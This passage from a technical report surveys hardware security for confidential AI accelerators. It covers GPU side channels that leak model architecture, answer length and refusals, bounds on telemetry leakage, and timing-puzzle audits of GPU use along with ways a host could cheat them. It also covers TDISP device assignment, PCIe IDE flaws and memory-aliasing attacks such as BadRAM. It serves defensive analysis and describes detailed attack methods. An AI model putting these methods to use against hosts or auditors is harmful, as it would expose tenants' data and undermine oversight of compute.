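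Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Veiled Pathways*, built channels of both kinds between programs on the same NVIDIA GPU. On a desktop card, the memory ran at 405 MHz when idle and jumped to 9,251 MHz when any program started, even an empty one. A sender could therefore encode a message in how long the frequency stayed high. The receiver read the frequency through NVIDIA's management library, which did not require administrator rights.

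The video encoder's reported utilisation revealed more. For a large video, it rose to 100% and stayed there for a time proportional to the video's frame rate, length, width and height. A program that polled this figure could estimate the size of another user's encoding job. This worked when the programs shared the GPU under MPS, a mode that divides the computing cores and memory between them but leaves the video engines shared.

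NVIDIA's stricter mode, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), gives each tenant separate cores, memory paths and engines. Miao and colleagues found that the tenants still compete for the same PCIe bandwidth, so one can signal another by slowing the other's transfers. NVIDIA could close the first two channels by withholding the frequency and utilisation figures, but that would not close the PCIe channel, because the receiver only has to time its own transfers.

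*PAGE404* (2026) describes a similar problem on Grace Hopper, an NVIDIA product that combines a CPU and a GPU and can move memory pages between them in hardware. An attacker in another MIG partition could observe the effects of page migration to identify the architecture of a victim's language model and infer some information about the prompt. The attacker could also learn about the CPU work of a tenant that was not using the GPU.

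Putting the attacker and victim on separate GPUs doesn't fully solve this. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a program on one GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in the server's main memory and timed the reads. The victim's transfers to or from the other GPU passed through the same memory controller and slowed those reads.

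The amount of data the victim transferred mattered less than how widely it was spread across memory. At a fixed 4 GB per second, transfers over many memory pages lengthened the attacker's reads by a median of 80 nanoseconds compared with transfers that reused a few pages. The likely cause is the IOMMU, which keeps recent address translations in a small cache. When a transfer touches more pages than the cache covers, the IOMMU has to read its tables from main memory, where it competes with the attacker. The signal vanished when Song and colleagues turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. They never observed the table reads directly, so this explanation is an inference, though a well-supported one. It implies that the IOMMU, which keeps the two tenants out of each other's memory, also helps one spy on the other.

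With this method they estimated the length of a language model's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between estimated and true lengths. They tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, when its refusals were shorter than its other answers. The attack only works if the victim writes steadily to main memory, and it failed on about a third of newly started victim processes. A production serving system that sent its data in bursts did not leak measurably.

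The attackers in these studies are other tenants, who infer the victim's transfers from delays to their own. A hostile host is better placed because it can time the victim's transfers directly. Song and colleagues' attack crossed the boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts, but it's an open question how well it would work on a GPU in confidential mode. If the driver reuses a small set of bounce buffers, the victim's transfers may touch too few pages to produce much of a signal.

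### What the H100 leaves in view

There are few published measurements of leakage in confidential mode itself. The most detailed are in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the H100 study. Gu and colleagues conclude in their slides for the conference version that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

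Part of that context is in the command queues. The driver in the confidential VM and the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU's resources, exchange messages through two queues in shared memory. They encrypt the contents of each message but leave the message and queue headers in plaintext. To read these headers, a hostile host first has to find the queues in the machine's memory. This is easy because NVIDIA's software keeps a table of 129 addresses that lists every part of the queues, and the first entry is the address of the table itself. The host only has to check whether each 4,096-byte page starts with its own address. For a VM with 64 GB of memory, that takes about 17 million comparisons, which is trivial for a server.

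From the table, the host can find the pointers that show which message comes next, as well as each message's sequence number and length in queue slots. Gu and colleagues say that when a message fills more than one slot, its length identifies the command type with high accuracy. They read these fields from the hypervisor, so this part of the evidence shows what a host can see. They also argue that a host could change the pointers to make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands, which would threaten integrity.

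Gu and colleagues recorded every memory transfer between the driver and the GSP over the whole life of one confidential VM. There were 4,394 transfers, with 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because sending the request took up most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes were visibly slower. An observer who timed the exchanges could therefore guess which transfers were large, even though the request that states the size is encrypted.

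This falls short of an attack. The researchers collected the timings with their own logging code and inferred that a host monitoring the queues could do the same. They recovered no key, weight or prompt. The transfers they timed were small internal ones, whereas customers' models and data travel through the copy engines. If a timing shows only whether a transfer was large or small, it contains at most one bit of information, so the 4,394 timings contain at most about 550 bytes over the whole life of the VM.

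The host can also see smaller traces of activity. When a program on the GPU causes a memory fault, it advances a pointer that the host can read through BAR0, so the host can count faults. The host can also see the signed commands that wipe released memory, because the driver does not encrypt them. If bulk data crosses shared memory in the 517 KB pieces that Asad and Grunseid measured, a host watching the bounce buffers could probably estimate a transfer's size to within about half a megabyte.

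### An upper limit on leakage

It is possible to put a ceiling on what a throttled reading can leak without knowing anything about the attacker's method. Suppose the host gets one reading every Δ seconds, and each reading is a number of *b* bits, which can take 2^*b* values. In *T* seconds the host collects *T*/Δ readings. The complete record can take at most 2^(*bT*/Δ) different forms, so it can't distinguish between more secrets than that. The most it can reveal is therefore

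*bT*/Δ bits.

Telemetry with 8-bit readings can leak at most 80 bits per second at ten readings per second, and at most 8/60, or about 0.13, bits per second at one reading per minute. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10^12 bits. The table gives the shortest time in which each secret could leak in full.

| Secret | 10 readings per second | 1 reading per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 3.2 seconds | 32 minutes |
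| 10 MB of fine-tuned parameters | 11.6 days | 19 years |
| 1 TB of model weights | about 3,200 years | about 1.9 million years |

Slowing the readings by a factor of 600 makes little practical difference to the first and last rows. The weights were already too large to extract at ten readings per second, and half an hour is still a short time to wait for a key. Throttling matters most for secrets of intermediate size, such as a small set of fine-tuned parameters or a long confidential document. It gives activity patterns almost no protection, because one bit is enough to show whether the accelerator is busy.

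The formula holds only if the readings are the only channel. Six sensors of the same kind can leak up to six times as much as one. If the accelerator sends a reading early or late depending on its workload, the delay also carries information. The ceiling also doesn't cover what the host measures itself. With a cooperating sender on the other GPU, Song and colleagues used memory delays, without telemetry, to send data at 20 bits per second with almost no errors. This is 150 times the ceiling for one 8-bit reading per minute. At 20 bits per second, sending a 256-bit key would take 12.8 seconds, and sending a terabyte would take roughly 12,700 years. An organisation worried about such channels might instead cap the total data leaving a secure enclave, as discussed later with the SL5 draft standard.

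### Why a patient attacker can wait

A deliberate sender can get fairly close to the ceiling if it can control the sensor well. Accidental leakage is usually far below it, because noise from other activity hides the signal. Throttling makes the attacker collect readings more slowly, but the attacker can still average them.

If each reading contains random noise with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* independent readings has noise of σ/√*n*. Suppose that one bit of a secret changes a chip's power draw by 0.1 watts and the noise is 5 watts. The attacker learns almost nothing from a single reading. With 40,000 readings, the noise in the average falls to 5/200, or 0.025 watts, and the attacker can identify the bit correctly about 98% of the time. Collecting that many readings takes 67 minutes at ten per second and about four weeks at one per minute. If the accelerator doubles the noise,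 the attacker needs four times as many readings.

The calculation depends on the secret staying the same and the accelerator using it repeatedly. Model weights fit both conditions well. Encryption keys may not, because they can change before the attacker has averaged enough readings. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically before it runs out of fresh initialisation vectors. Customers can adjust that policy. Frequent replacement is less useful against a deliberate sender, which could leak an old key after its replacement. A host that had kept a copy of the traffic encrypted with that key could then decrypt it.

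A well-known precedent for restricting a meter is the energy meter in Intel's processors, which Linux used to let ordinary programs read. In *PLATYPUS* (2020), Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used repeated readings to extract cryptographic keys, including keys inside SGX, an Intel TEE for individual programs. Operating-system updates then restricted the meter to privileged users. This did not protect SGX customers, whose threat model treats the privileged user as the attacker, so Intel also changed the processor's microcode to make the reported energy less revealing.

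*Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) described an attack that doesn't read the power meter, so restricting access to the meter doesn't prevent it. Modern processors lower their clock speed when they approach a power or heat limit. Power use depends slightly on the data being processed, so the clock speed and the time a calculation takes do too. By timing a server's replies over a network, the researchers extracted a secret key from software written to run in constant time. GPUs also adjust their clock speeds, so a vendor that hides only the power readings may leave them open to a similar attack.

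### Padding, constant time and noise

Changing the activity is more effective than hiding measurements of it. Padding makes every transfer the same size, and it would add almost no overhead to the H100's internal transfers. Padding all 4,394 of them to 4,096 bytes would bring their total to 18 MB over the life of the VM. For customer data, a VM could pad a 4 KB prompt to a full 517 KB piece, which takes about 50 microseconds to send at 10 GB per second.

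But padding hides only the size of a transfer. To hide when the accelerator is working, the VM would have to send dummy data whenever it had nothing real to send. A service that normally uses the link 5% of the time would send 20 times as much data. The accelerator would also have to do dummy calculations so that the power meter didn't show when it was idle, and the customer would be paying for a fully loaded machine around the clock.

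Constant-time operation makes every request take as long as the slowest one. Applying this to whole answers would defeat the length and refusal attacks of Song and colleagues, which depend on how long the model keeps generating. If answers average 300 tokens and the limit is 2,000, the average answer would occupy the accelerator nearly seven times as long as necessary. After *Hertzbleed*, a careful designer would also fix the clock speed and give up the extra speed the chip can reach on easy work.

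Random delays or noisy readings add much less overhead, but they are the weakest defence because the attacker can average out the randomness. They suit secrets that change often. For the GSP transfers, Gu and colleagues recommend either constant-time handling or added noise, but they did not measure the overhead of either.

Song and colleagues tested two defences against their own attack, and with either one the attacker could do no better than guess. The first places tenants on different memory controllers, and a victim on another controller changed the attacker's read time by less than a nanosecond. This works against a spying tenant but not against a hostile host, because the host decides where to place each tenant. The second defence evens out the number of memory pages that the victim touches.

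### Who needs the telemetry

Operators have good reasons to want readings that customers would rather hide. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention data centres with millions of nodes, where technicians have to upgrade and debug hardware remotely. Temperature readings once a minute are enough to notice a failing fan, but power readings at that rate will miss a spike that lasts a tenth of a second. An operator who can't see such spikes may take much longer to find out why a job keeps crashing. Throttling telemetry to hide activity patterns can therefore reduce availability.

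A regulator might also want to use telemetry to check whether a company is secretly training a model on GPUs that it has declared for some other purpose. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that ordinary GPU counters make poor evidence for this, because a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress them. The H100 has no sealed log that an auditor could check afterwards.

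Monfared and colleagues set out four situations. In the hardest, the auditor trusts neither the host nor the GPU. In the others, the auditor can rely on a TEE on the host alone, on confidential mode covering both host and GPU, or on a trusted host but not the GPU. Even confidential mode does not guarantee a full account of GPU use, so they concentrate on the hardest case and try to do without the counters.

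They give the GPU work and measure how long it takes. One kind of puzzle is a brute-force search with a hash function, which keeps many cores busy. Another is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last, so extra cores don't help. A third is a set of large matrix multiplications, like those in AI models. A separate test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory by measuring how quickly the GPU can access it.

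In each round, the challenger sends puzzles that include a fresh random number, starts a clock and waits for a hash of the answers. It checks the hash and subtracts an allowance for network delay from the measured time. After many rounds, it checks that the average time is no more than 1/λ, where λ is the lowest acceptable rate. For example, if λ is half a round per second, the limit is two seconds. A GPU that is also running a hidden training job should take longer to answer.

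An untrusted host can interfere with this evidence, though less easily than with a counter. The host cannot produce a correct answer unless some hardware does the work. But it carries every message, so it can add delays, and a slow answer doesn't prove the GPU was busy with something else. It could also send the puzzles to a spare GPU while the one under audit runs the hidden job. Monfared and colleagues argue that the matrix puzzles are hard to offload to CPUs, small GPUs or distant clouds. An identical GPU in the next server seems much harder to rule out.

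The procedure as written also has a loophole, because the challenger includes only correct answers in the average. A cheat could send a wrong answer whenever it was running late. To prevent this, the challenger would have to count wrong and missing answers as failures. The puzzles also use considerable power and generate heat, which takes away from the GPU's legitimate work. Monfared and colleagues describe the measurements as heuristic indicators of use and do not claim they are proof.

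If the auditor trusts the accelerator's firmware, the accelerator could sign its detailed readings, encrypt them for the auditor and send them in reports of fixed size at fixed times. The host would carry the reports without being able to read or alter them. It could still discard them, but the auditor would notice the gap.

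## Trusted device assignment: locking the host's configuration in place

The H100's bounce buffers keep data secret from the host, but they are slow. A newer approach lets the accelerator read and write the VM's private memory directly. The host still enumerates the accelerator and chooses its addresses, but the accelerator then locks those settings and reports them to the VM, which checks them before sending anything secret.

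The PCIe protocol for trusted device assignment is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). According to Solomon's *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (2023), PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, introduced it as an optional extension after almost two years of work. Intel's implementation is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO, while Arm has its own form of device assignment for CCA.

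The approach could be much faster than using a bounce buffer. A sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries roughly 64 GB per second in each direction, so loading 160 GB of weights could take about 2.5 seconds if the link were the only limit, compared with at least 16 seconds through a bounce buffer.

### A trusted component at each end

The hypervisor sits between the VM and the accelerator, so TDISP relies on a trusted component on each side of it. Intel (2025) describes both in its architecture specification for TDX Connect. On the host, the TEE Security Manager (TSM) protects the VM and controls which devices can reach it. On Intel servers, the TSM consists of new circuits in the root complex and the TDX module, the security firmware that already isolates confidential VMs. On the accelerator, the Device Security Manager (DSM) locks the configuration, reports it and tracks the device's state.

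The TSM and the DSM communicate over an encrypted SPDM session. The hypervisor carries their messages by copying each one to or from a mailbox on the device. The hypervisor can delay or discard a message, but it cannot read or forge one.

TDISP assigns interfaces, which may be smaller than a whole device. An interface is typically one PCIe function with its registers and other resources, and an accelerator can have several. The TDX module allows only one VM to own an interface at a time.

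### Encrypted links and trusted packets

Once the accelerator can access private memory, the packets on the PCIe link may carry plaintext data. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), another part of the PCIe standard, encrypts and authenticates these packets.

IDE has two forms. Link IDE protects a single hop, so a switch in the middle decrypts each packet and encrypts it again. Selective IDE protects the whole path from the root port (the root complex's end of the link) to the device. TDX Connect uses only Selective IDE to protect VMs, so the customer doesn't have to trust the switches. The switches still have to route the packets, so the addresses they use must stay readable.

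The TDX module generates random 256-bit keys and installs them in the root port and the device. Each direction has separate keys for writes, requests that need a reply, and replies, so a set has six keys. The module can install a new set while the link is running.

Each IDE packet has a T bit, which a device sets to 1 on requests from an interface that a VM has accepted. The IOMMU uses this bit to check whether the packet should be allowed into the VM's private memory, because encryption doesn't show that. The root port decrypts and authenticates the packet first, so another device can't get into private memory by setting the bit on an unprotected packet.

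On an ordinary server, the host could edit the IOMMU entry that maps the accelerator's address 0x5000 to physical page 0x81234000. TDX Connect gives the IOMMU a second set of tables for trusted packets, and only the TDX module can write the register that points to them. These tables point to the protected page tables that the CPU uses for the VM. Address 0x5000 therefore maps to the same page for the accelerator and the VM's code, and the hypervisor cannot redirect one without the other. The hypervisor still manages the original tables, which the IOMMU uses for all other packets.

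The module also has to block two ways around the tables. An old translation in the IOMMU's cache could let the accelerator access a page that the VM has given up, so the module won't let the hypervisor remove a private page until the CPU and the IOMMU have cleared the old entries. Some devices can also store translations themselves and send physical addresses that skip the normal lookup. Intel says the module might refuse to enable this feature on external devices unless something else checks their accesses.

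### The four states

The DSM keeps each interface in one of four states.

| State | When it applies | What the interface does |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | By default, while the host configures the interface | Rejects trusted requests, and should hold no secrets |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | After the host has finished and asked for a lock | Reports its settings to the VM; any change causes an error |
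| RUN | After the VM has accepted the interface | Handles the VM's secret data; an unauthorised change causes an error |
| ERROR | After a forbidden change or another security failure | Rejects trusted requests and must not expose the VM's data |

On an Intel server, an accelerator goes through them roughly like this:

1. The host enumerates the PCIe devices and sets up the IOMMU in the usual way, with TDX Connect switched off. It then asks the TDX module to switch TDX Connect on for that part of the root complex. From this point, the module restricts the host's access to the root port's encryption and routing registers and to the IOMMU's own BAR.
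2. The hypervisor asks the module to connect to the accelerator. The module opens the SPDM session, collects the accelerator's certificates and signed firmware measurements, and sets up the IDE keys.
3. The hypervisor gives the interface to the VM as an ordinary, untrusted device. The VM sees that it supports TDISP and asks for it as a trusted one.
4. The module sends a lock request. The DSM checks that the configuration meets its security requirements, locks it and produces the interface report, which includes the function's ID and the address ranges of its registers.
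5. The hypervisor asks the module to map the registers into the VM's address space and to prepare the trusted DMA tables. Both mappings are only pending, so neither works yet.
6. The hypervisor hands the report and the attestation data to the VM. The VM hashes them with SHA-384, and the module compares the results with the hashes it stored earlier. If they match, the hypervisor has not altered the documents. The VM still has to decide whether it trusts this accelerator, its firmware and its settings.
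7. The VM accepts the register and DMA mappings, which makes them active, and asks for the interface to start. The module sends the start request and the DSM moves the interface to RUN.

The host therefore keeps control of enumeration but can't repeat it during a job. To renumber the buses, the host must first remove every interface in that part of the root complex from its VM, disconnect the devices and switch off TDX Connect.

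The attestation data in step 6 may be out of date, because the hypervisor can store it when it connects the device and give the same copy to many VMs. To check the current firmware, a VM can supply a fresh random number and request new measurements. The device signs these measurements with a key that belongs to its root of trust, so a fault in the higher-level firmware that runs the SPDM session isn't enough to forge them.

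Intel's specification still contains a drafting question about whether the tenant or the hypervisor is responsible for attestation. It must be the tenant, because the tenant doesn't trust the hypervisor. As with the H100, a VM that accepts whatever it receives gets very little protection from the protocol.

### A BAR at the wrong address

Suppose the host wants to intercept the commands that a VM writes to its accelerator. The VM expects the accelerator's 16 MB register region to be at physical address 0xE1000000. Before locking the interface, the host sets the accelerator's BAR to 0xE3000000 and places a device it controls at 0xE1000000.

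The lock succeeds because 0xE3000000 is a valid address for the region. The DSM has no access to what the host has reported to the VM. The host then asks the TDX module to map the VM's register pages to 0xE1000000.

A check in step 7 catches this when the VM tries to accept the register mapping. The TDX module keeps a table showing which interface owns each page of device addresses. The host supplies the entries, so it could name the accelerator as the owner of pages that belong to the other device. But the acceptance command also checks that the mapping agrees with the interface report. In simplified form, the report puts the accelerator's registers at 0xE3000000, but the mapping leads to 0xE1000000, so the VM rejects the interface. The mapping was still pending, so the VM has not sent any commands or data.

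Even if a trusted write reached the other device, link encryption should still prevent the device from decrypting it, because the device doesn't have the accelerator's IDE keys.

The host could instead set everything up correctly at first. The VM checks the report, accepts the interface and starts loading model weights. The host then writes 0xE3000000 to the BAR. The DSM detects the change and moves the interface to ERROR, where it stops accepting trusted requests and must not reveal what it holds. To continue, the VM has to ask the host to unbind and rebind the interface, then repeat the checks.

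The host has gained no information about the weights and has altered nothing that the VM will later use, so confidentiality and integrity hold. But it has stopped the job with one register write, and it can do so again after every restart. Under Intel's specification, the hypervisor is "in full control" of unbinding and can take any interface from any VM.

The VM may not find out immediately that an interface is in ERROR, because under TDISP each vendor decides how software discovers this. Cadence, a chip-design software company, also lists mismatched random numbers and an insecure IDE link among the conditions that produce a TDISP error message, so a customer may not be able to tell an attack from a fault.

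If a VM asks the hypervisor to remove an accelerator at the end of a job, the hypervisor could report success without doing it. The VM might then reuse a buffer that the accelerator can still read and write. Intel tells VMs to confirm the accelerator's state with the TDX module before they release any memory.

### What the customer now has to trust

TDISP removes the hypervisor, host operating system and administrators from the trusted computing base for confidentiality and integrity. The customer instead has to trust the CPU's root complex and the firmware that controls it.

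The table compares this with NVIDIA's bounce buffers, which also exclude the host's software.

| Component | With bounce buffers | With TDISP |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Handle ciphertext | Carry encrypted messages and request changes |
| CPU security firmware | Protects the VM's memory | Also controls link keys, trusted DMA tables and register mappings |
| Root port and IOMMU | Pass ciphertext to the accelerator | Handle plaintext and decide which memory the accelerator can reach |
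| PCIe switches | Pass ciphertext | Pass ciphertext |
| Accelerator | Reads what the VM puts in shared memory | Reads and writes the VM's private memory |

Data sent through an encrypted bounce buffer stays encrypted until it reaches the GPU, but IDE's protection ends at the root port. A flaw in the root port or the IOMMU could therefore expose plaintext that a bounce buffer would have kept encrypted.

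Trusted device assignment also gives the accelerator more power over the VM. Gu and colleagues note that under TDX Connect, the VM must add the device to its trusted computing base before the device can access private memory. A GPU with malicious firmware could already steal any data the VM sent it. With direct access to private memory, it might also read the VM's disk keys or change the code the VM runs.

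The CPU's security firmware has had serious bugs of its own. In February, Intel (2026) released fixes for several flaws in TDX modules, which it rated high severity as a group. One was a race condition that might let a hypervisor gain extra privileges. In the same month, Google researchers published *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review of version 1.5 of the module carried out with Intel's help. They found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has since patched, and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*.

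That review focused on moving VMs between servers and running VMs inside other VMs. TDX Connect gives the module several more functions, including parsing messages from devices and managing the IOMMU. Each one adds code that a hostile hypervisor can try to exploit. I/O protection also can't make up for a failure of the CPU's memory encryption, such as the one reported in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

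Trusted device assignment only slightly improves the secrecy of activity patterns. If the driver moves its command queues from shared to private memory, the hypervisor will no longer be able to read the plaintext queue headers that Gu and colleagues could read on the H100. But it can still detect when each VM starts and stops using the accelerator, and anyone who can record traffic on the link can count and time the packets.

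### Intel, AMD and Arm

The hypervisor manages the machine's resources, so it has to request most changes to the trusted DMA tables and the IDE keys. Security depends on which component can reject those requests.

On Intel servers, the TDX module controls both. The hypervisor supplies memory for the tables and issues the commands, but only the module can write the protected IOMMU registers, and it generates the keys itself.

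AMD gives the TSM's role to its platform security processor, which is separate from the cores that run the hypervisor, according to a diagram in *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)*, a set of Linux Plumbers Conference slides by Linux developers. TDISP makes the TSM responsible for the security of the assignment, so the hypervisor shouldn't have final control over keys or trusted mappings on AMD either. But AMD may divide the IOMMU work differently from Intel. Williams (2025) writes in *PCI/TSM*, a cover letter for a set of Linux patches, that every major platform vendor has a TSM with its own interface and capabilities.

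*ACAI* (2023), a research prototype for Arm, relies on IDE to protect against physical attackers and to make requester IDs impossible to forge. It therefore requires that only a trusted monitor can access the root port and its configuration. *ACAI* leaves it to the manufacturer to keep the keys safe in protected memory, either inside the root port or elsewhere on the host. It also assumes that the attestation reports cover the root port, so that a customer can check that IDE is present. A commercial Arm server might not meet all of these requirements.

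A customer comparing the three should check that host software cannot write the trusted DMA tables or read the root port's keys in any of them. Write access to the tables would let it point the accelerator at the wrong memory, and the keys would let it decrypt a recording of the link.

### Three flaws in link encryption

In December 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three flaws that Intel employees had found in the IDE specification. Because the flaws are in the specification itself, a chip can follow it and still be vulnerable.

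CVE-2025-9612 may let an attacker reorder encrypted packets without the receiver noticing. Order matters because software often uses one message as a sign that another has arrived. Suppose an accelerator writes its results to a buffer in memory, and the VM then reads a register to see whether the job has finished. The results should arrive before the reply. If an attacker holds back the results and lets the reply through, the VM will read whatever was in the buffer before.

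CVE-2025-9613 involves the tags that match replies to requests. When a reply takes too long, the requester gives up and may use the same tag for another request. If the late reply then arrives, or an attacker injects a packet with the right tag, the requester could mistake it for the reply to the second request. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) warns that the reply could end up in the wrong security context, which would threaten confidentiality as well as integrity.

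CVE-2025-9614 can arise when the host moves a device from one VM to another. If the link doesn't discard old packets or change keys properly, a delayed write from the first VM's session may take effect in the second VM's session.

The attacker needs physical or low-level access to the link and must create particular traffic patterns. Intel (2025) describes the attacks as highly complex and says they require a privileged user of the host's system software. Intel and AMD both rate each flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10.

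That score is low partly because most attackers don't have privileged access to a server. This doesn't make a confidential VM safer, since it is meant to resist the host's owner, who has that access. The complexity of the attacks is a better reason to be less concerned, and none of the three notices describes an attack that recovered real data.

PCI-SIG has drafted a specification change, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement", that will go into versions 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can also apply it to PCIe 5 systems. CERT Coordination Center tells manufacturers to follow a separate erratum as well, and tells users to install the resulting firmware updates. It warns that operating systems and applications may not notice an attack, because IDE works at a lower level. For CVE-2025-9614, Intel also recommends moving to the first production release of TDX Connect.

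The CERT Coordination Center lists Intel and AMD as affected, NVIDIA as not affected, and Arm as unknown. NVIDIA gave no explanation. NVIDIA's existing bounce buffers use their own encryption and message counters, so these flaws shouldn't let a host alter the data inside them.

### What works today

Companies began announcing TDISP products well before customers could run them. *Announcing Intel TDX Connect Support on Intel Xeon 6*, a post by Intel employee AnandP, reported hardware support on many Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. It said that NVIDIA planned to support the approach on Blackwell and that Microsoft had committed to it for future Azure machines, but that the operating systems and devices would probably not be ready until later in 2025.

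In its December 2025 advisory, Intel still expected the first production release to come with version 2.1 of the TDX module. Intel now lists a new command interface for "a simplified Intel TDX Connect architecture", dated September 2026, among the non-final documents it has released for review, so some of the commands behind the seven steps may change.

AMD's documents also describe unfinished work. Its *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) was at revision 0.91 in July 2025. AMD says the IDE flaws may affect its EPYC 9005 processors, which suggests that the chips include the encryption hardware. Customers may still be unable to assign an accelerator through it.

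Linux developers split their work into four phases. The first covers device authentication and link encryption on the host, and the second lets the VM lock and accept a device. The third sets up private DMA and register access, and the fourth adds attestation. In March 2025, Williams expected a complete Linux solution for even one vendor to take several more kernel releases. Gu and colleagues report that Linux 6.19 added initial support for authentication and link encryption in February 2026, which corresponds to the first phase.

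With only that phase, a server can encrypt the link to an accelerator but can't give a VM a locked interface to check. Later kernels may have added more. Vendors keep their own versions of Linux, so a cloud company could offer a working system before the standard kernel supports it.

| Component | Announced or in draft | Documented state |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6 with performance cores | Production TDX Connect, expected with TDX module 2.1 | Hardware support; command interface under review in September 2026 |
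| AMD EPYC 9005 | SEV-TIO | Firmware interface at revision 0.91 in July 2025 |
| Linux | Four phases of support | Initial authentication and link encryption in version 6.19 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Direct access to the VM's private memory | Bounce buffers only in driver 590 |
| Microsoft Azure | TDX Connect in future confidential VMs | In early development when announced |

A customer who wants a confidential GPU should therefore expect bounce buffers unless the provider can name a supported combination of CPU, firmware, kernel, GPU and driver that avoids them. An attestation report showing the interface in use would be better evidence than a product announcement.

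NVIDIA makes both the Vera CPU and the Rubin GPU in Vera Rubin, its newest rack-scale system, so a customer would have to trust NVIDIA's CPU hardware and firmware instead of Intel's or AMD's. This reduces the number of manufacturers involved, but one company's mistake could affect both chips. NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's own chip-to-chip connection, joins the CPU and GPU, and PCIe IDE does not protect data on that link.

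Even on NVIDIA's own Vera CPU, the operating system or hypervisor can still handle enumeration, discovering devices and assigning their addresses, unless NVIDIA gives that job to protected firmware. NVIDIA lists Rubin as a platform for confidential computing, but that doesn't establish whether firmware or host software performs enumeration. Until NVIDIA documents a change, it is safer to assume that host software still does.

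## Attacks on memory setup before protection begins

A confidential VM checks its accelerator fairly late in a server's start-up. By then the CPU has a map of which addresses lead to memory and which to devices, and a record of who owns each page. The VM's protection and every check it makes on the accelerator depend on both. But the server builds them early, while host firmware and ordinary processor cores are already running, and the customer distrusts the software on those cores.

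If the host falsifies the map or the record at that stage, the later checks still pass because they use false data. Since late 2024, researchers have published four attacks of this kind on AMD's SEV-SNP, one of which also works on Intel's SGX.

### The record of who owns each page

The hypervisor chooses which physical page each of a VM's addresses maps to. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes how a hypervisor could exploit this on SEV-ES, the AMD technology that preceded SEV-SNP. Suppose a VM has a password check at address 0x1000 that returns zero when the password is correct, and an unrelated function at 0x2000 that always returns zero. The hypervisor can't make meaningful changes to either page because they are encrypted, but it can swap them. When the VM then calls the password check, it runs the other function instead and accepts any password.

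SEV-SNP prevents the swap with a page-ownership table, which AMD calls the reverse map table (RMP). Every 4 KB page has a 16-byte entry that records its owner and, if the owner is a VM, the one address where the page should appear in the VM's memory. The processor checks the entry before every write and some reads. The table takes up about 0.4% of memory, or 16 GB on a server with 4 TB. It also has entries for device addresses, including PCIe BARs.

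A table that large doesn't fit on the chip, so AMD keeps it in ordinary memory, where its own entries protect it from the hypervisor. This protection works only once the table is complete. Until then, AMD relies on the platform security processor, a small Arm core on the same chip, to keep the hypervisor out.

### BadRAM: a memory module that misreports its size

At boot, the processor reads each memory module's size, speed and configuration, as the University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* explains. This information is stored on a small chip on the module, the SPD chip. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes an attack that rewrites the chip's data. According to SecurityWeek, a trade news site, the altered modules reported twice their real size.

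Suppose a 32 GB module reports a capacity of 64 GB. The processor sends it addresses with one bit too many, and the module ignores the extra bit. Address 0x1000 and the address 32 GB above it then reach the same memory cells, an effect called memory aliasing. Real servers spread addresses over several modules, so the pairs follow a more complicated pattern. The ownership table has a separate entry for each address, so one entry can assign the page to a VM while the other lists it as a spare page belonging to the hypervisor. When the hypervisor writes to the spare page, the ownership check passes and the VM's memory changes.

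The hypervisor sees only ciphertext through the alias, but it can save old ciphertext and put it back later. It can also rewrite the ownership table through an alias. De Meulemeester and Wilke broke SEV-SNP's attestation this way, with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to the module. David Oswald, another of the researchers, told The Record for its article on *BadRAM* that AMD's technology was "built on the assumption that there is no aliasing".

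AMD rated the flaw, CVE-2024-21944, 5.3 out of 10 for severity. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, an attacker needs physical access, control over BIOS updates, or kernel-level access to a server with a non-compliant module. Kernel-level access is the main concern for a cloud customer. The Record reports that some manufacturers leave the SPD chip unlocked, so software can rewrite it without anyone opening the server.

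AMD has since added a check for aliases at boot. Intel already had one for TDX and for the current server version of SGX, along with a hardware defence that *BadRAM* also lists. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) describes the idea behind this defence. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and the design uses one of them to mark each line that protected software has written. An ordinary read of a marked line returns a fixed value, so an attacker can't collect ciphertext. If protected software reads an unmarked line, the system treats this as a sign of attack.

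The mark catches an alias between an address outside the protected region and one inside it. It can't distinguish two addresses that are both inside, so another mechanism, such as the check at boot, has to catch those aliases.

### Battering RAM: an alias that appears after the check

A memory map that is correct when checked at boot can be changed later. The same research group showed this in 2025 with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The board passes addresses through unchanged during boot, so the check finds no aliases. An attacker can then flip a switch to make the board redirect addresses.

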